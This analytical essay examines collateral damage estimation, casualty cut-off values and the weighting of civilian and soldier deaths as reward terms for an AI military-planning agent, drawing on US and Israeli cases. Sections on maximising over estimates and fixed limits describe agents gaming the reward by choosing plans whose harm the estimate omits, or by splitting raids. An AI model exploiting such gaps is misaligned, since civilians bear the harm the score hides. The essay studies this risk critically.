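The affected area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors times the fraction of the building inside the hazard area. The population density comes from a table for the region, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is the share of people there who are likely to become casualties, and is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for people outdoors. For people in buildings near the target, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies within half the hazard radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half of the radius reaches the building. Analysts add up the results and round up to a whole number.

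Suppose planners want to attack a depot near a school and a house. The school has two floors of 100 by 60 feet, and half of it lies in the outer half of the hazard area. The house has one floor of 40 by 25 feet and lies close to the target. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Building | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Casualty factor | Casualties by day | Casualties by night |
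|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 6,000 | 7 / 0 | 0.25 | 10.5 | 0 |
| House | 1,000 | 1 / 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | 12 | 3 |

If the staff had a cut-off value of 5, it could rate the strike "low" on condition that it took place at night.

These totals match the 12 and 3 expected deaths in the day and night versions of plan A, but they include injuries as well as deaths. The instruction uses "casualty" for both, and the worksheet has no step that separates them. If a third of the 12 casualties die and wC is 0.75 per death, plan A scores 10 − 3 = 7. If the designer instead enters all 12 casualties as deaths, it scores 10 − 9 = 1. The designer has to either set a weight per casualty or guess how many of the casualties die.

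The result is also sensitive to small changes. If one corner of the school lay within half the hazard radius, the school's factor would become 1.0, and the daytime total would rise from 12 to 43 even though the affected area stayed the same. Density matters just as much. The Joint Chiefs base the densities on normal patterns of activity but let analysts replace them with observations of the particular place. In a war, displaced families may be sleeping in the school. At 10 people per 1,000 square feet, the night total would be 18 instead of 3. The Joint Chiefs therefore warn analysts never to present the estimate as a precise casualty count.

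### What the number leaves out

The Joint Chiefs list several limits of their method. It assumes that weapons work as designed and that crews deliver them as planned. It leaves out pedestrians and passing cars unless analysts can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as when a strike sets off a weapons store, because analysts cannot measure or predict them consistently. The tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil, but a weapon's effects can reach significantly further on flat open ground.

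The Joint Chiefs do not require a collateral damage estimate for direct-fire weapons such as tank guns and machine guns, and in 2015 they had no joint method for cyber operations. A squad that attacks a village with rifles and machine guns would therefore have no official figure for C, so a designer could not use this method to add civilian harm to the reward of Corbett's squad agent. The simulated cyberattack on air defences that Maathuis and Cools studied would have no official figure either.

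Mistaken identity may be the most serious omission. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs report that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The calculation starts after somebody has identified the target and does not include the probability that the identification is wrong. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Six drones had followed a white Toyota for eight hours, and analysts feared it was carrying containers of explosives. The driver was an aid worker bringing water containers to his family. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said publicly that the strike fitted a typical pattern of misidentification and passing civilians.

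An error of this kind distorts both M and C in the weighted sum, because the planners enter a positive M for a target that has no military value and leave the people they misidentified out of C. The 2003 strikes on Iraqi leaders that Garlasco describes hit none of their intended targets, which shows that an attack can often fail to achieve the expected M even when the target is real.

Collateral damage estimates also leave out most harm that develops after the explosion. But if a strike on a chemical plant could release a toxic cloud, or a strike on a dam could cause a flood, specialist agencies estimate the casualties and analysts add them to the total. If a strike cannot avoid damaging a power line that serves civilians, and nothing else is at risk, analysts rate it "low" at level 5. The worksheet has no line for mental harm or for people who die because a hospital lost power or a town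 lost clean water, although those deaths would count under Gillard's test if a planner should have foreseen them. Damage to buildings affects the rating at earlier levels but is never included in the casualty figure.

### The strike at al-Jadidah

On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a building in the al-Jadidah neighbourhood of west Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers on its second floor. The bomb killed them and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. More than 100 civilians died, according to the Pentagon's report.

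Defense Daily described the approval process in January 2021, using documents released by US Central Command. Iraqi troops were within 65 metres of the building, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance of it for two days. The staff made no informal estimate just before the strike, because the threat was immediate and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there. Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the strike, did not know that over 100 civilians were inside. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that Richardson would not have approved it if he had known. The documents conflict on whether anyone had warned of a high risk to civilians.

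A full estimate might have changed the decision, but probably not because of the casualty figure it produced. Suppose the affected part of the building had 5,000 square feet and the table gave 4 people per 1,000 square feet. The estimate would have been 20 casualties, a fifth or less of the actual deaths, and would not have accounted for the explosives. John Emery, who has written about algorithms and due care in targeting, argues that the deaths were foreseeable and that the US failed to conduct a proper estimate and assumed away a high probability of civilian harm.

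Whichever explanation is right, a higher weight on civilians would not have changed the score. If killing the snipers was worth 2 points and the staff expected no civilian casualties, the strike scored 2 whether wC was 0.75 or 75. With 100 casualties and wC = 0.75, it would have scored −73. Raising a weight can make an agent more cautious only about harm that the estimate includes.

### Do the predictions match the outcomes?

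According to the Joint Staff's briefing, the method is based on computer models of weapons physics, backed by weapons tests and direct combat observations. This evidence can show how far fragments fly or how much blast a wall withstands, but it cannot be used to check population figures, such as how many people were sleeping in a particular school.

*Civilian Casualties: We Need Better Estimates—Not Just Better Numbers*, a 2018 study Lewis co-wrote, found that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data." Calibration would mean comparing forecasts with outcomes over many strikes. If analysts had predicted 3 casualties for each of 100 strikes, and their forecasts were accurate, the strikes should have caused about 300 in total. The study allowed that the method might overestimate harm in some situations, in which case better calibration would give commanders more freedom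 of action. A 2010 Joint Staff study had already asked for forecasts to be compared with outcomes. Lewis told Defense Daily that this had not happened because the work lacked dedicated resources and anyone responsible for promoting it.

The Pentagon replied that the process is rigorous, that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, and that it does not need statistics on how well its estimation software works in operations. Lewis disagreed strongly, citing differences that researchers observe between predicted and actual harm. He also described a systematic problem of strikes on buildings causing civilian casualties that nobody anticipated during approval. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, suggested that no available data show proper calibration. On the public evidence, the critics have the better case, because updating the weapons data does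 not establish how well the software works in operations. The Pentagon may hold better evidence in classified files, but outsiders cannot check it.

Lewis said that in 2011 he found drones ten times more likely than manned aircraft to cause civilian casualties. In some cases, an operator or analyst knew that civilians were present, but the information did not reach the commander. The casualty formula has no term for poor communication within a targeting team, so two strikes with the same estimate can carry different risks.

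After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon still expected to issue an instruction on civilian harm by the end of 2021, but Military Times' *US revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023) reported its release in December 2023. The 52-page document also covers what to do after a strike has harmed civilians. A thorough investigation at that point could establish the actual harm, which could then be compared with the estimate made before the strike.

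Calibration would help with only some kinds of error. If every estimate were half the true figure, doubling wC would correct the reward. Errors that vary from one plan to another are harder to fix. The method may overstate the harm to people in nearby buildings, because it makes cautious assumptions about weapon accuracy and rounds the radii up. But it ignores passers-by, so no single value of wC can correct both errors.

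### Maximising over an estimate

The method gives the designer an uncertain value for C but no weight for it, because the formula does not answer the fifth question. The designer must therefore get wC from another source.

An expected value also does not distinguish a one-in-ten chance of 120 casualties from a certain 12. The level 5 figure is not a full expected value, because it assumes that none of the excluded events happens. Suppose the estimate is 3, but there is a one-in-fifty chance that the building contains hidden explosives, in which case the strike would kill or injure 150 people. The expected number is then 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 150, or about 6. Most such strikes would turn out close to the estimate, so a staff might carry out dozens before seeing the error.

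An optimiser makes these errors worse even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose every available plan would really cause 10 casualties, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 or 15. A staff with one plan gets the right figure on average. If it prepares two plans and picks the one with the lower estimate, it finds a 5 three times out of four, and the average estimate for the chosen plan falls to 7.5. With ten plans it finds at least one 5 more than 99.9% of the time, though the real harm is still 10. Human planners face the same problem, but they compare a few plans, while an agent may try a very large number in training.

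These errors were random. The method's exclusions are systematic, so an agent can learn to use them. It needs no intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, and a plan whose harm falls outside the estimate pays no penalty for it. If an agent trained with the level 5 figure as C, its reward would favour certain kinds of plan:

| What the estimate misses | Plans that would score too well |
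|---|---|
| Passers-by | Attacks on busy roads rather than occupied buildings |
| Secondary explosions | Attacks on weapons stores beside homes |
| Deaths from loss of power or water | Attacks that cut supply lines to a city |
| Displaced people in public buildings | Night attacks near schools that the tables show as empty |

Corbett's squad agent showed that a planning agent can collect points without doing what its designer wanted, but it is not evidence about collateral damage estimates. The risk with those estimates follows from the gaps in the method, and its size in practice would depend on which actions the simulator offers.

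The designer could train without the formula and count the simulated civilians who die instead. This would remove the casualty factor and its sudden jumps, and the simulator could include passers-by, displaced families and hidden explosives. But somebody still has to decide how many of each to include, and the agent will again score well wherever the simulator has too few. Using a pessimistic figure for C, such as the casualties that only one strike in twenty would exceed, would make rare disasters count for more. The level 5 calculation does not provide that figure, because it gives only a single total for each time of day, with no range.

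A more practical check is for analysts who did not design the reward to estimate the harm from the agent's preferred plans with a different method. If their figures are much higher than the agent's, the agent has probably found a gap in the first method. The check loses its value if the designer then trains the agent on the second method, because the agent can learn the gaps in that one too.

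## Have armed forces put a number on acceptable civilian deaths?

Some armed forces have set numerical limits on expected civilian deaths, and a designer who needs a value for wC might look to them. The best documented is the US cut-off value, and a strike expected to kill more civilians than this needs a higher commander's approval. US forces used such limits from the early 2000s until 2018, and press reports describe similar ones in the Israeli army since October 2023.

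### From Mullah Omar to a limit of 30

Much of the public account of how the limits began comes from Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer interviewed by Defense Daily. He says nobody discussed a casualty limit as such before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commander, or sometimes a pilot or tank crew, judged whether an attack was proportionate. The armed Predator drone changed this by showing live video of a target to people far from the battlefield, including lawyers, who now had time to object.

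On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. A lawyer at US Central Command in Florida objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten, who ran the Predator cell under Lieutenant General Chuck Wald, replied that his team had watched Omar for three days and that the four were bodyguards, but he could not prove it. Wald had to hold fire, and Omar drove away. This is only Gersten's side of the argument.

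Several months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. As Gersten describes the purpose, if the limit had been six and four people stood near the target, Wald could have gone ahead and the lawyers would have had to stand down. Nobody would have needed to settle who the people were, because the strike would have been within the limit even if all four were civilians.

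During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush had to personally approve any strike expected to kill 30 civilians. Garlasco, the former targeting chief, called 30 "the magic number" in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007). AlterNet's *Why Do Airstrikes in Afghanistan Keep Killing Exactly 30 People?* (2009) instead puts the threshold at more than 30, and Common Dreams' *How many civilian deaths are acceptable* (2009) puts it at 50. Senator John Kerry asked the Pentagon about the policy in May 2009, after an air strike in Afghanistan caused mass casualties, and the Pentagon classified its answer.

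### Limits that changed with the target

Allied limits on civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan varied by country, by operation and over time, according to Lattimer's *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (2023), which draws on a book by Craig Jones. The United Kingdom and some other European states accepted fewer deaths than the United States did. Governments keep these limits secret, so Lattimer says only that the median seems to have been in single digits.

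The limits also varied with the target. According to Gersten, the limit was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, so an officer needed permission for any strike that the staff expected to kill a civilian. A limit of zero applies only to forecast deaths, so a strike within it could still kill civilians. In January 2016, according to WBUR (2016), the United States acknowledged 15 civilian deaths from its strikes on Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, a figure that others disputed.

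Defense Daily dates the end of the zero limit to late 2016, but Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported a higher tolerance that April, so the change may have come in steps. Military Times also uses the term differently, treating a target's "non-combatant value" as a forecast of the civilian deaths from striking it. The value is zero for a machine-gun post that a pilot can hit with no chance of killing civilians. Gersten uses the term in both senses, so readers of a leaked figure have to find out whether it is a forecast or a limit.

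In 2015 and 2016 Gersten was a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State. When a strike would exceed his limit, he called his superior, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who eventually told him to call Central Command directly. Gersten says he woke its head, General Lloyd Austin, to ask for a value of 15. By his account, Austin approved every such request and told him to do what he thought best.

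The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018. Its spokesman, Mike Howard, said the department had not found them "to be either effective or useful."

### What the number decides

Geoffrey Corn and Wald, the general who had to let Omar go, defend such limits in The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*. Corn is a retired Army lawyer who was once the Army's senior adviser on the law of war, according to CERL's *Corn refutes claims that Israel's rules of engagement became more permissive*. He and Wald argue that a limit determines only who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. As the expected harm rises, the decision passes to a commander with more experience and a wider view of the campaign. A commander whose forecast is below the limit must still take precautions and judge proportionality.

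If the limit is 20, a strike on a single sentry that would probably kill 15 civilians is within it but would almost certainly be unlawful. A strike on the enemy's main headquarters with 25 expected civilian deaths is above the limit, but a higher commander might lawfully approve it. David Deptula, a retired general who directed the air operations centre in 2001, says the zero limit went far beyond what international law requires.

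Gersten's account of the Central Command conference fits this description poorly. Review by a higher commander adds scrutiny, but Gersten says Central Command wanted a number that would end the lawyers' objections. If lawyers did stop objecting whenever forecast civilian deaths were within the limit, the limit worked as a legal test, even though nobody had designed it as one. Both accounts may be accurate, since a staff could seek higher approval for strikes above the limit and treat those below it as permitted.

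### Why a cut-off value is not a weight

To read a cut-off value as an exchange rate, we would have to assume that it marks the point where harm exactly cancels advantage. The implied weight would then be the advantage divided by the limit. For the limit of 30 in Iraq, and with invented scores for M, the result differs for every target:

| Target | M | Limit | Implied wC (M ÷ limit) | Break-even deaths if wC = 1 |
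|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command bunker | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | 60 |
| Air-defence radar | 10 | 30 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Fuel truck | 3 | 30 | 0.10 | 3 |

A single weight on civilian deaths would allow 20 times as many for the bunker as for the truck, but under the single limit both strikes go to Washington at the same forecast number of deaths. The limit did not make 29 deaths acceptable for a truck, so it does not imply that the Pentagon valued a civilian near a fuel truck at a twentieth of one near a bunker.

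Limits that vary with the target do not imply a single weight for civilian deaths either. Suppose killing bin Laden scores 30 for military advantage and killing a low-level commander scores 3. Bin Laden's limit of 30 civilian deaths then implies a weight of 1 per death. At that weight, killing the low-level commander would justify up to 3 deaths, but his limit was zero. Ruling out a single expected death for him would require a weight above 3, which would lower bin Laden's limit to below 10. If the zero limit also ruled out a one-in-a-hundred chance of one death, the weight would have to exceed 300.

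A single weight on civilian deaths could fit both limits, at least for whole deaths, if bin Laden had more than 30 times the military value of a low-level commander. But Gersten describes the limits as guidance from the president and senior commanders about how much harm they would tolerate, and he does not mention anyone deriving them from scores of military value.

Below the limit, the number of expected deaths doesn't affect who approves the strike. With a limit of 30, a local commander can approve a raid that would probably kill one civilian and a raid that would probably kill 29. A weighted sum with wC = 0.3 gives the first raid a score of 9.7 and the second 1.3 if M = 10 for both. If a designer copied the limit into a reward as a fixed penalty for 30 or more expected deaths, the agent would choose the raid with 29 deaths over the raid with one for a slightly higher M.

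The same design would reward splitting a raid into smaller ones, because a limit on each strike doesn't limit the total. Two raids with 25 expected deaths each would avoid the penalty that a single raid with 50 would incur. A hundred raids with 29 expected deaths each would add up to 2,900 without any of them reaching the defence secretary. Lattimer quotes a description of the coalition's strikes on Mosul and Raqqa as "death by a thousand proportional strikes."

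A cut-off value delays the strikes above it. Gersten says that when there was time to discuss a strike, the discussion took hours. If the target is likely to leave within the hour, a plan that needs approval from Washington loses most of its expected advantage, whether the forecast is 31 deaths or 300. The cut-off therefore lowers M for every strike above it, but doesn't specify how much weight each death gets.

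### Arguments for keeping and dropping the number

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, defends cut-off values as a "forcing mechanism". She thinks that without them, or something similar, nothing would make commanders entering a new theatre discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars adds that air crews and their commanders need a check because they are too far from the people on the ground. He told Defense Daily that there is strong evidence that lower limits reduce civilian harm.

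That evidence is difficult to interpret. Forces tend to lower their limits when the fighting is less urgent or when leaders are insisting on restraint in other ways, and either could reduce deaths regardless of the limit. The coalition relaxed its limits around the time of the battle for Mosul, a dense city. Woods's comparison would be more convincing if it covered similar targets in similar places under different limits. He also says he would worry less about the removal if he thought the Air Force understood the harm it caused.

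Deptula argues that a very low limit can lead to deaths, because holding back strikes prolongs the campaign and gives Islamic State more time to kill people. The weighted sum in the first section leaves out those deaths unless the designer counts preventing them as part of M. Deptula also warns that if expected civilian deaths always ruled out an attack, the enemy would surround itself with civilians. His argument applies to a limit that officers treat as a ban. A limit that only requires a telephone call restricts strikes less, and by Gersten's account the call always ended in approval.

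Gersten himself objects that a number agreed beforehand cannot allow for the confusion and speed of combat, which commanders train for throughout their careers. Every strike he requested was approved, which gives him some support, because a rule that never stops a strike seems to add only delay. But he may have called Austin only about strikes he was already sure of and dropped the doubtful ones himself. If so, the limit had an effect that the record of approvals does not show. A list of the strikes he considered but never requested would help settle this, but the published interview does not include one.

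Garlasco, who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX on protecting civilians, also thinks the limits served little purpose, but his reason is that the forecasts were unreliable. When he planned strikes on Iraq in 2003, his team used historical census figures. A strike forecast to kill 25 civilians may really kill 50, so an officer with a limit of 30 would not refer it to the person who should decide. This is an argument for better forecasts, which a weight on civilian deaths would need just as much.

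Lattimer reports the concern that an upper limit hides the duty to reduce harm below it, or even works as a licence to kill. Deptula gives an example of how planners can reduce harm below a limit. When Iraqi forces placed air-defence missiles next to mosques in the 1990s, he had his aircraft drop 500-pound bombs filled with concrete, which destroy by impact rather than explosion. If an ordinary bomb would kill 10 people, a limit of 30 gives planners no reason to consider this alternative. Any positive wC would favour the concrete bomb, but only if somebody had included it among the options.

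### Does a number pull judgment towards it?

Critics of cut-off values worry about anchoring, the tendency of a first number to influence later estimates even when people know it is irrelevant. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, volunteers watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of the UN's members were African countries. The median guess was 25 percent for those who saw 10 and 45 percent for those who saw 65.

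Likewise, a commander with a limit of 20 might see 15 deaths as moderate, when 15 would have seemed shocking without the limit. The experiment makes this plausible, but it shows little about the size of the effect. The volunteers were guessing a fact they did not know, with little at stake, while a commander has training, legal advice and responsibility for the result. On the other hand, a cut-off value comes from the commander's superiors, so it carries much more authority than a wheel.

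To test how much a limit on civilian deaths affects officers' legal judgment, researchers could give them the same strike plans, tell half of them that the limit is 5 and the other half that it is 30, and compare which plans each group approves as proportionate. The limit has no bearing on lawfulness, so the two groups should agree, and any difference would measure the limit's effect.

Strike records could also contain signs of anchoring, such as forecasts that cluster just below the limit. In 2009, AlterNet noted with suspicion that reported tolls in Afghanistan were often exactly 30. This is weak evidence of anchoring, because the tolls were reported after the strikes, while the limit applied to forecasts, and because people often choose a round number when they estimate a death toll. Even a real cluster in the forecasts could mean either that commanders were approving strikes up to the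 limit or that analysts were adjusting their estimates to avoid asking for permission.

### Reported limits in Gaza

The most detailed recent claims concern the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the IDF had loosened its constraints on expected civilian deaths. One source, quoted by Common Dreams, said the number of civilian deaths permitted in an attack on a senior official had risen from dozens in earlier operations to hundreds.

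In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, which it described as a system that marked suspected Hamas members for attack. According to Fortune (2024), the Israeli army reportedly decided that up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable for each junior operative, and often struck the operatives at home with unguided bombs. Common Dreams puts the figure for senior officials at more than 100. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a later +972 investigation that drew on accounts from 15 intelligence officers, again reported three-digit figures for senior commanders.

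The New York Times published its own investigation in December 2024. Its central finding, according to The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, was that immediately after the Hamas attack the Israeli army gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike a wide range of military targets where up to 20 civilians might die. Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* says the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped to choose or check targets. The newspaper also found that the army had relied on contested methods for assessing the risk to civilians, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*.

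The army accepted that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but told the Times that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. In its earlier reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that it attacks only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality and precaution. It also called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), and rejected "outright" the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. Michael Schmitt notes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that neither Lavender nor Gospel, a system that suggests buildings as targets, estimates civilian harm. If so, the limits on civilian deaths were applied at a separate stage, when officers planned and approved the strikes.

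RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully assess the claims, including those of +972, unless the army opens its systems. The +972 and Times investigations both report a limit of about 20, though they may have shared some sources. +972's sources describe permission to kill up to 20 civilians, whereas the Times describes authority for mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that risked killing that many.

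Wald and Corn defend the change on the second reading. They argue that a campaign with up to five divisions needed quick decisions by tactical commanders, so the army had good reason to move authority down the ranks. They object that the Times cited strikes that killed many people and left out the proposals that commanders had refused, and they say the newspaper itself acknowledged that the army tightened its rules again in November 2023. Their defence depends on whether mid-ranking officers still judged proportionality carefully for each strike. If so, the higher limit mainly saved time, but +972's sources describe officers who treated the limit as a settled answer instead of making that judgment.

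Strike records give some indirect evidence. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the Times used the group's data on 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The data show that high tolls were common, but not what officers had forecast or who had approved the strikes.

The bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 comes closer to showing how many civilian deaths planners expected. The Israeli army said it had killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander, and destroyed tunnels beneath the buildings. Airwars counted at least 126 civilian deaths, 69 of them children. Lattimer argues that planners must have expected a toll on that scale, because more than 110,000 registered refugees lived in 1.4 square kilometres and the craters were consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. He first says the army accepted several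 times more civilian harm than US and British forces did against Islamic State, and later says it accepted several orders of magnitude more. The figures he cites support only the first claim, since 126 is about eight times the 15 that Austin approved and about four times the limit for bin Laden.

Even that comparison is flawed, because the US figure of 30 was the most that officers could accept without asking for approval, whereas the other figure is what an army probably accepted. The president could have gone above 30.

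JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (December 2025) reports that an Israeli operation in March 2025 aimed to kill four senior Hamas officials and killed 483 civilians, including 183 children. That is about 121 civilians for each official. The article says even Israeli experts rejected the claim that this was proportionate. The ratio is based on actual deaths, while the legal test depends on what planners expected. It also leaves out any gain besides the four officials.

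JURIST also criticises an Israeli spokesman who, in December 2023, called a ratio of two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive." A ratio for a whole war is of little use for judging any one attack. Suppose 49 strikes each kill one fighter and no civilians, and a fiftieth kills one fighter and 100 civilians. The average is two civilians per fighter, but the fiftieth strike may still be unlawful.

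### What would happen to a published weight

Governments have kept these limits secret, and the public learned of them from former officers, anonymous sources and journalists. A government that published wC would be doing something new, and would probably be accused of deciding how much a civilian life is worth. Wald and Corn can defend a cut-off value against that accusation by saying that it decides only who approves a strike. A designer who publishes wC = 0.5 cannot say this, because the reward lets 5 points of advantage make up for 10 civilian deaths. If a staff uses the score only to rank plans, the government can at least say that an officer judges each attack separately.

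Governments would also come under pressure to change the weight. US limits went from 30 to zero for most targets and then up again, and the Israeli army reportedly raised its limits within hours of the Hamas attack. If publishing wC made it embarrassing to lower during a war, the scores for M would be easier to change. With wC = 0.5, the score for striking a junior fighter worth 2 points reaches zero at 4 expected deaths. If the staff raises the fighter's value to 10 points because the war has become more serious, the score reaches zero at 20, even though the published weight is the same. Just Security quotes remarks from the Times in which Israeli officials described this kind of change, saying the army was now hitting targets it would not have considered valuable enough in smaller conflicts. For outsiders to be able to check the weight, a government would also have to publish its rules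 for scoring M.

Allies in Iraq and Afghanistan set different limits for their own forces. A coalition that shared one planning agent would therefore need either a common weight or a separate ranking for each country. With a cut-off value instead, each country could refuse to take part in a strike above its own limit.

Commanders would also want exceptions to the published weight. Austin could grant exceptions by telephone because a cut-off value leaves the final judgment to a person. An agent in training applies the weight to thousands of simulated attacks without consulting anyone, even in the rare case that a commander would have treated differently. Staff officers could still overrule its plans afterwards, but if they did so as regularly as Austin approved Gersten's requests, the Pentagon's reason for abandoning cut-off values would apply to the weight too.

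## How are a force's own losses weighed against civilian lives?

Suppose a staff can attack a command post in a village with either a missile or a ground raid. It expects the missile, fired from a safe distance, to kill 6 civilians and none of its own soldiers, and the raid to kill 2 civilians and 2 of its own soldiers. If both would destroy the post, the military advantage M is the same, so the missile strike scores M − 6·wC and the raid scores M − 2·wC − 2·wL. The raid kills 4 fewer civilians but loses 2 soldiers, so it scores higher only if one soldier counts for less than two civilians (wL < 2·wC).

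With wL = 2, wC = 0.5 and M = 10, the strike scores 7 and the raid 5. If the designer lowers wL to 0.75, the raid scores 7.5 and beats the strike. In practice M would rarely be the same for both plans. Soldiers inside the building can capture documents or notice that the intelligence was wrong, but they can also fail to reach it. With the first set of weights, capturing documents worth 2 points would bring the raid's score level with the strike's.

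### What soldiers owe to civilians

The American philosopher Michael Walzer made the best-known argument for the raid in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). An older doctrine allowed soldiers to cause civilian deaths that they foresaw but did not intend, if the deaths were in proportion to the aim. Walzer thought this too easy to satisfy, and added that soldiers must try to reduce the harm and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. He placed the limit roughly where further risk would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. The loss of two soldiers would probably fall within that limit, but Walzer did not give a number of civilians per soldier.

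In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, ranked a state's duties when it fights terrorists. They put the state's own civilians first, then uninvolved foreigners in territory the state effectively controls, then its soldiers, and then uninvolved foreigners in territory it does not control. They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state needs a strong reason to endanger him. They also held that the state is not responsible for terrorists living among civilians where it has no control. They wrote that endangering soldiers there instead of bystanders would mean accepting that responsibility "for no reason at all", a passage that Geiss (2012) quotes and criticises in *The Principle of Proportionality*.

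If the ranking is strict, no number of foreign civilians outweighs one soldier, and no finite wL can express that. But Kasher and Yadlin keep a separate requirement of proportionality, so they do not permit unlimited civilian deaths. Their ranking also makes the relative weight of soldiers and civilians depend on who controls the village. If the army administers it, the villagers come before the soldiers and the staff should choose the raid, but if it lies just beyond the army's lines, the staff may choose the missile. A reward with one wC for all civilians cannot reproduce this, so the designer would need a separate weight for each zone.

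Avishai Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, and Walzer replied in 2009 that an army should take the same care around foreign civilians as it would around its own citizens. They imagined that Hezbollah had seized an Israeli kibbutz, and varied who was trapped inside: Israeli citizens, foreign volunteers who support Israel, foreign protesters, or villagers from southern Lebanon. They argued that the army should fight the same way in all four cases, because soldiers are armed and trained and bring the danger with them, while the people inside have no such protection.

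Their rule requires a staff to be consistent, but it does not set how many of its own losses the staff should accept to save a civilian. If the staff would send in the raid to save four of its own citizens, it must also send it to save four foreigners. A government that took little care of its own citizens could follow the rule and still kill many foreigners. A designer who adopts the rule cannot give foreigners a lower wC, but must still choose the ratio of wL to wC.

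Later philosophers have questioned whether "soldier" and "civilian" are the right categories. *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (Dill and Schubiger, 2021) describes a now dominant theory, reductive individualism, which holds that a person's liability to be harmed depends on how much they contribute to an unjustified threat. A munitions worker would then count for less than a child, but only if the worker's side lacks a just cause. Planners rarely know enough about the people in a building to apply this theory, and the law protects all civilians equally unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

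Bohrer and Osiel (2013) contrast Kasher and Yadlin's position with Margalit and Walzer's, and argue that the debate has neglected the different levels of war at which commanders judge proportionality. They also find that international law is unclear on how far a state may go to protect its soldiers if this significantly increases civilian deaths.

### Is a soldier's safety a military advantage?

The proportionality rule compares civilian harm with military advantage and does not mention the attacker's losses, so they count only if sparing soldiers is itself a military advantage. When they ratified Additional Protocol I, Australia and New Zealand declared that the advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. The legal scholars Yoram Dinstein and Michael Schmitt take a similar view, while William Fenrick and Gary Solis reject it. Yves Sandoz thinks that absolute security for one's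 own soldiers does not justify heavy civilian casualties.

Geiss takes a position between these two. He counts soldiers' safety only when it is a concrete and direct gain, as when a strike destroys a tank that is firing on them. Choosing a safer method over a more dangerous one gives no such gain, because the staff may never carry out the more dangerous one. In the example, Geiss would not let the staff count the two soldiers it would have lost in the raid as part of the missile strike's advantage.

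Counting spared soldiers as military advantage can change whether a strike is approved. If the command post is worth only 2 points, the missile strike scores 2 − 3 = −1 at wC = 0.5 and fails a test that requires a positive score. If the staff credits the strike with sparing two soldiers at 2 points each, the advantage rises to 6 and the strike passes with a score of 3. The staff could increase this credit by assuming that the alternative raid would be bloodier. Avoiding a raid that would cost 10 soldiers would add 20 points, enough to offset 40 expected civilian deaths.

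The experts at the ICRC meeting in Quebec raised a similar objection. Many refused to count soldiers' safety in planned operations, because an army can keep its soldiers safe by not attacking. They added that an attacker could manipulate the rule by sending more soldiers into danger to justify more civilian harm. Some would have made an exception for Australia, New Zealand and states outside the protocol. A few other experts would have counted soldiers' safety in every attack. One would never have counted it, because soldiers accept risk as agents of the state and cannot shift it onto civilians.

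A reward that subtracts actual own losses gives a strike no credit for a raid that never happens, but it can still favor an attack that the law forbids. One Quebec expert, who otherwise counted soldiers' safety, used NATO's high-altitude bombing in the 1999 Kosovo campaign as an example. In it, a target justifies at most 5 civilian deaths. Flying low would kill 5 civilians and endanger the pilot, while flying high would kill 7 and keep the pilot safe. The expert concluded that the pilot's safety cannot justify the two additional deaths.

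In the weighted sum, suppose M = 5, wC = 1, and the low-flying pilot has a one-in-ten chance of dying. The high flight scores −2 and the low flight scores −0.1·wL, so the agent flies high whenever wL exceeds 20. If the designer first excluded every attack with excessive civilian harm, without counting own losses in that check, wL would affect only the choice among the remaining attacks.

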